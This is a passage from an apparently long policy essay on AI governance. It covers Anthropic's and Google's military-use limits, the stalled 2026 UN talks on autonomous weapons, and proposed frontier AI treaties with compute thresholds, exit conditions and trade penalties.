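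The contract's weaknesses are more serious. It restricted the Pentagon only when it used Claude, so the Pentagon could use another company's model for the same purposes. It lacked the kind of definition of lethal autonomous warfare that diplomats had spent years trying to write. Nobody outside the military could check compliance. Other governments had no part in the contract, so it did not reassure rivals. Küsters and Conradie make this last point about Western states, arguing that restraint puts one side at a disadvantage without much benefit unless other countries make verifiable commitments. The same reasoning applies to companies. Anthropic's restraint put it at a disadvantage, and its competitors could take the work.

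### Google's promise on weapons

Google had faced a similar choice eight years earlier. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which then used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

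The promise still allowed Google to work with armed forces. Pichai said at the time that the company would continue to do so in other areas, and it later won a share of the Pentagon's cloud computing contract. Other companies took over the work on Maven, and the project continued to grow. Claude eventually became part of it without breaching the limits Anthropic had set.

Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The change left Google with no public rule of its own against building autonomous weapons, though it did not formally break the Future of Life Institute's pledge, which covers fewer weapons and which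 Hassabis and DeepMind had signed in 2018. OpenAI had dropped a general ban on military and warfare uses from its policy a year earlier. By September 2026, Biddle (2026) had reported close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

A company can change a principle on its website without asking anyone. Google's promise probably lasted as long as it did because skilled employees cared about it and military AI was a small part of the business, and both can change. A contract term is harder to abandon quietly because the customer must agree to the new wording, but it lasts only as long as the customer is willing to keep buying.

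Anthropic's limits have held up better than Google's under much greater pressure. The company gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations but accepted the loss of a large customer to keep the last two. That is one case over less than a year, and Anthropic could still drop those two. For now its terms apply to hardly any of the Pentagon's classified work, because the department has moved that work to other companies' models.

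## How the UN stalemate shaped later strategies

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons, again without committing to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners responded by calling for a forum shift, moving the negotiation to another body whose rules or membership make agreement easier. Many efforts to govern frontier AI also avoid forums where one country can block an agreement. But there is little evidence that their designers learned this from the weapons talks, and the treaties they propose usually depend on the United States and China joining.

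### The November 2026 conference

The seven countries that proposed negotiations in October, including Austria and Brazil, wanted a result within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their plan called for 25 days of meetings in 2027, after which an expert group would deliver a draft protocol. The plan did not specify which weapons to prohibit. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) described a slower alternative from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on the subject, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

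On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Support was lower for firmer commitments. Halfway through the review conference in November, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, counted only about a dozen that wanted one finished within a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128.

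The United States and Russia had already shown resistance in September. On the last day of the expert group's session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries might prevent any agreement. Their officials removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the text, according to *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report.

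On the eve of the November conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. On the opening Monday, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States then proposed five years of discussions on voluntary guidelines.

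Delegates spent the rest of the week looking for wording that everyone could accept. Løvold followed the drafts.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
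| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so the final text omits them.

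Lex International, which Beatrice Fihn founded, publishes Løvold's newsletter and wants a treaty, so Løvold is not a neutral observer. The delegates also discussed the late drafts in private. The headline blames both countries, but in the account of the last hours only Russia objects to particular words.

The consensus rule formally treats every country alike, and Austria could have blocked the final text as easily as Russia blocked the earlier ones. But failure to agree meant no new rules, which suited Russia and not Austria. Running out of time therefore put pressure only on the majority that wanted rules, and it made most of the concessions.

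The rule also let Russia block a treaty it could have declined to join, since a CCW protocol binds only the countries that accept it. Perhaps Russia expected a treaty to put pressure even on countries that stayed out, as supporters of the landmine ban say that treaty did.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Fihn told the Associated Press that states had put off the problem for two more years. Another campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger", NPR reported.

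The wording partly supports Nakamitsu. The 2023 mandate, which Automated Decision Research reproduces, asked the expert group to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". States have now asked for the instrument itself and set a date. But its rules may be binding or voluntary, and any party can still refuse to adopt it. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol. Governments accepted such a mandate anyway, and negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, because Russia and the United States can refuse in 2028 just as they could in 2026.

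### Three explanations of the deadlock

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer blamed the stalemate on the campaign's strategy, arguing that it had copied its message, its demand for a ban and its approach to the forum from campaigns against very different weapons. The phrase "killer robots" drew attention but also made the weapons sound like science fiction and let opponents call the talks premature. The campaign also had too little government support, with only 30 parties backing a ban and no country taking the lead as Canada had on landmines and Norway had on cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer cited research suggesting that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of states, including some influential ones, support it.

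Ninety-eight states now support a legally binding instrument, well above the roughly 64 that make up a third of the UN's members. Many of them want a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions, which is easier to support than the ban that the 30 states wanted. Campaigners and friendly governments have also followed some of Rosert and Sauer's advice, such as writing a duty of human control into the rules. The deadlock continued anyway. Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis may explain why support grew slowly, but not why such broad support achieved so little in 2026.

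A second explanation is that powerful states want the weapons. This explains who objected, but not why their objections were enough to block a treaty. Russia, China and India stayed out of the negotiations on landmines, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the treaty. The other countries still finished the treaty in 14 months. Their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to countries that supported a ban.

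The third explanation is the choice of forum, because a minority that wants to keep a weapon can block a treaty only where the rules give it a veto. A different forum might have produced a treaty, but it would not have changed what Russia and the United States wanted, so they might not have joined.

The landmine campaign left the CCW after one failed conference in 1996, and the cluster munitions campaign did the same ten years later. The campaign against autonomous weapons has stayed through disappointing conferences in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Charli Carpenter gave several reasons for this in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, written for World Politics Review after the 2021 conference. The pandemic had kept campaigners and diplomats from meeting informally, the harm was still mostly speculative, and activists disagreed about exactly what was wrong with the weapons. The campaign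 also needed a government with enough money and commitment to host separate talks.

Carpenter thought campaigners had used the CCW mainly to recruit friendly states rather than to persuade the states that held out. The growth in support since then fits that view. She also predicted that governments would next discuss a treaty outside Geneva, but they kept discussing it in Geneva for another five years.

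Rosert and Sauer recommended staying in the CCW and changing its consensus rule. Consensus is a tradition there, and they argued that the convention allows majority voting. In November the majority made concessions instead. A vote might have produced a negotiating mandate, but it could have driven away the military powers whose membership is the CCW's main attraction.

### The alternatives

Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed at least eight other ways to agree on rules for military or frontier AI. The table lists a link to the CCW talks as "stated" only if the people behind an effort gave those talks as a reason for it.

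| Route | Who can block it | Are the United States and China bound? | What it has produced | Link to the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | No single country | No, its resolutions are not binding | Yearly votes and informal consultations | Stated |
| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | Only if they join | No treaty on autonomous weapons | Stated |
| US-led declaration on military AI | Nobody, but any country can decline to endorse it | The US only politically, China not at all | A list of good practices | Inferred |
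| AI summits | Nobody, but any country can decline to sign | Only politically, when they sign | Declarations, institutes and a scientific report | Not stated |
| Company commitments | Each company, for itself | No, the promises come from companies | Published safety policies and tests | Not stated |
| US-China dialogue | Either government | Only politically | An understanding on nuclear weapons and an agreed incident channel | Inferred |
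| Manchester Compact | Possibly any G20 member | Not yet | A proposal | Not stated |
| Frontier AI treaties | Any country whose membership the treaty requires | Only if they join | Proposals by researchers and campaigners | Not stated |

The General Assembly can get around a veto by adopting a treaty itself or setting up a conference to do so, but it can't make the objectors join. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. In 2017 a conference that the Assembly had set up adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the states that own nuclear weapons stayed away.

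Max Tegmark apparently had such a move in mind when he urged frustrated states, in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". He blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". Løvold likewise concluded that governments would have to pursue legal rules outside the CCW. Belgium, one of the seven proposers, had warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the forum. These are the clearest cases of people citing the deadlock as a reason to go elsewhere, and they all concern weapons.

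A treaty among willing states would follow the landmine example most closely. Austria and New Zealand, which Carpenter named as possible leaders, were among the seven proposers in 2026. They would have to pay for the talks and decide whom to invite. If they invited only supporters, they could probably agree on strict rules quickly, but those rules would bind few of the most advanced armies.

The US-led declaration takes the opposite approach, with weak rules and a major military power in charge. The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, for example, to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and build in ways to switch off systems that misbehave. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

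The declaration also covers software that only recommends targets, which falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The stalemate in Geneva may have made the declaration more attractive to some governments, but American officials already preferred voluntary measures and did not need the stalemate as a reason to support it.

#### Summits and company promises

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so their refusal would have blocked the statement there. India's summit a year later also ended in a non-binding declaration.

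The summits have had some practical results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists government institutes for testing AI in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places, and a scientific report with contributions from 33 countries. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without setting up a comparable body to test them.

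At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies including China's Zhipu promised to set thresholds for severe risks and publish safety policies. Such promises need no consensus because each company decides how to interpret its own. Several leading companies now report tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. When OpenAI withheld a model that failed its alignment tests in September 2026, it applied its own standards, and another company could apply weaker ones.

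#### The US-China dialogue and the Manchester Compact

Talks between the United States and China avoid most of the CCW's difficulty because Russia has no say in them. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement. The two governments have since reached an understanding on nuclear weapons and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. If an AI agent built in one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

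These talks include the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models, but not everyone else who might suffer from an accident. Either side can end them. Like the weapons debate, the talks cover human control, but neither government has said that the deadlock in the CCW led to them.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, nine days after the CCW conference ended. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and it normally decides by consensus, so Britain may face the same problem Austria and Brazil faced in Geneva.

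The G20 gives Britain more flexibility than the UN talks on autonomous weapons allowed, because it issues political statements rather than treaties. In November 2025, other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg although the United States boycotted the summit. Britain could also invite willing countries to sign the compact separately. But Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British law on AI. If Britain waits for every country to agree, those that oppose the compact could also delay Britain's domestic rules.

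#### Whether Geneva was the reason

Scholefield and colleagues attribute the wave of AI policy since 2022 to the launch of ChatGPT, and the dates support this. Britain held the Bletchley summit shortly before the CCW's parties gave the expert group its 2023 mandate, and the companies made their promises in Seoul a few months later. The 2026 conference cannot have influenced any of this, though the slow talks before it might have.

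People who distrusted consensus also had older examples, such as the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN-backed body in Geneva that has not completed a treaty since 1996. Even the Future of Life Institute applied the lesson about consensus only to weapons in its November statement. The deadlock over autonomous weapons probably confirmed a suspicion many diplomats already had about large consensus forums, but this is an inference from circumstances.

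### Treaties with conditions attached

Researchers who propose a treaty on frontier AI usually start from a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compared several proposals and found that most set lower thresholds than American and European rules do.

| Proposal | Operations above which controls begin |
|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
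| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ |

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds all four limits. Bilge would prohibit outright any new training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, including one the size of Llama 3.1's. When researchers first proposed such limits, few models exceeded the higher ones. Every year of delay increases what companies would have to give up, and campaigners made the same argument for banning autonomous weapons early.

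Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Auditors would examine any model above a threshold, along with the company's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, because companies could continue unless the auditors found a serious problem.

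The auditors might not be able to tell, however. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The most sensitive tests also require access to a model's inner workings, and a government may give that access only to its own institute. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that institutes would have to accept each other's results. The American institute might have to call for a pause at an American company while the White House worried about falling behind China. A government could then protect its own companies without a formal veto.

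Other researchers want a framework convention, a broad treaty to which countries add detailed protocols later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. The CCW is such a framework, and its parties last adopted a protocol in 2003. Dates alone would not have helped in November, when the opponents could still reject every draft. A framework for AI would work better if a majority could adopt a protocol that bound only the countries that accepted it.

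Scholefield and colleagues also describe researchers who think competition between the great powers rules out any treaty soon. These researchers would instead strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and UN panels, and let countries choose which to take part in. This prevents one country from vetoing the whole effort, but it also lets countries choose the bodies that require the least of them.

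#### Conditions for starting

A treaty can reassure countries that fear being bound when their rivals are not, by taking effect only after those rivals join. But any country on the required list can then delay the treaty for everyone. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, requires 44 named countries to ratify it and has still not taken effect. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries and took effect in 1999. A frontier AI treaty that required both the United States and China to join would be harder to bring into effect than the landmine treaty, but each could join without fearing that it would be bound while the other was not.

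#### Conditions for ending

Companies and governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how to design such an ending for a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computation used in training. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that they often explain how one country can leave, but that none specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

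A fixed end date is easy to verify but a poor measure of danger. Developers who expected no extension could prepare to train much larger models as soon as the cap expired. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter, and some would see its power as a threat to their sovereignty.

Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The cap would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation would then specify conditions for raising it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead.

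The calculation applies to an outsider that has to build its data centre first. A signatory might already have enough chips, since companies also use them to answer customers' questions. Unless inspectors controlled those chips, that signatory could give notice, prepare in secret and begin a huge training run as soon as the four-month notice period ended. A longer period would give rivals more warning but make countries more reluctant to join.

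The new organisation's voting rule would matter as much as its conditions. One cautious government could keep the cap in place if raising it required every member's agreement, but one impatient government could end it if renewing it required the same. In the CCW, consensus favours countries that oppose new rules because the talks began without any, but the same rule could protect a strict cap in a treaty that started with one.

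### A treaty without the United States and China

The landmine treaty is the most hopeful precedent for going ahead without the great powers. According to Rosert and Sauer, it almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and influenced even countries that never joined. Carpenter makes a similar claim about several humanitarian bans. The 2025 withdrawals from the treaty show that this influence can weaken when governments feel threatened, but it lasted more than two decades.

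Some of that influence depended on features that frontier AI lacks. Photographs of people who had lost limbs to mines turned public opinion against anyone who still used them. Training a frontier model causes no injuries that could be photographed. Frontier models are also harder to replace than mines. If Austria and Brazil promised not to build superintelligence, that would not stop the companies most likely to build it.

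A coalition without the two powers would still have some economic leverage. Trager and his colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries that enforce safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell models in Europe. The supply of chips gives a few countries even more power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips.

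The game that Abraham and colleagues used gives a rough idea of how large a trade penalty would have to be. Suppose again that winning the race to AGI is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a race reduces both countries' payoffs by 1. A country gets 7 by racing against a careful rival and 6 by being careful too, so a penalty of more than 1, imposed only on countries that race, would remove the reason to cheat on a careful rival. If the rival is already racing, the country gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful, so the penalty would have to be more than 2.

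These penalties are an eighth and a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. Losing access to Europe might hurt an American company that much. But a government that expected AGI to decide who dominates the world would probably accept the loss, and it could threaten the coalition in return. The Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American military support, so neither is likely to cut off American companies to enforce a treaty that the US government opposes.

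A treaty among willing states has a better chance of influencing how people use AI. It could ban weapons that target people without human control, or AI systems that impersonate people. Strikes and frauds have identifiable victims, and a company that sells in many countries may prefer to build one model that meets the strictest rules. Even if some outsiders ignored the treaty, its members would still be safer from the companies and armies that complied.

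Stigma is much less useful against a dangerous AI capability than against a weapon like landmines. An army that keeps laying mines mostly harms people near its own battlefields, so each country that stops makes some people safer. If one company outside a treaty built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the treaty's members would be in as much danger as everyone else.
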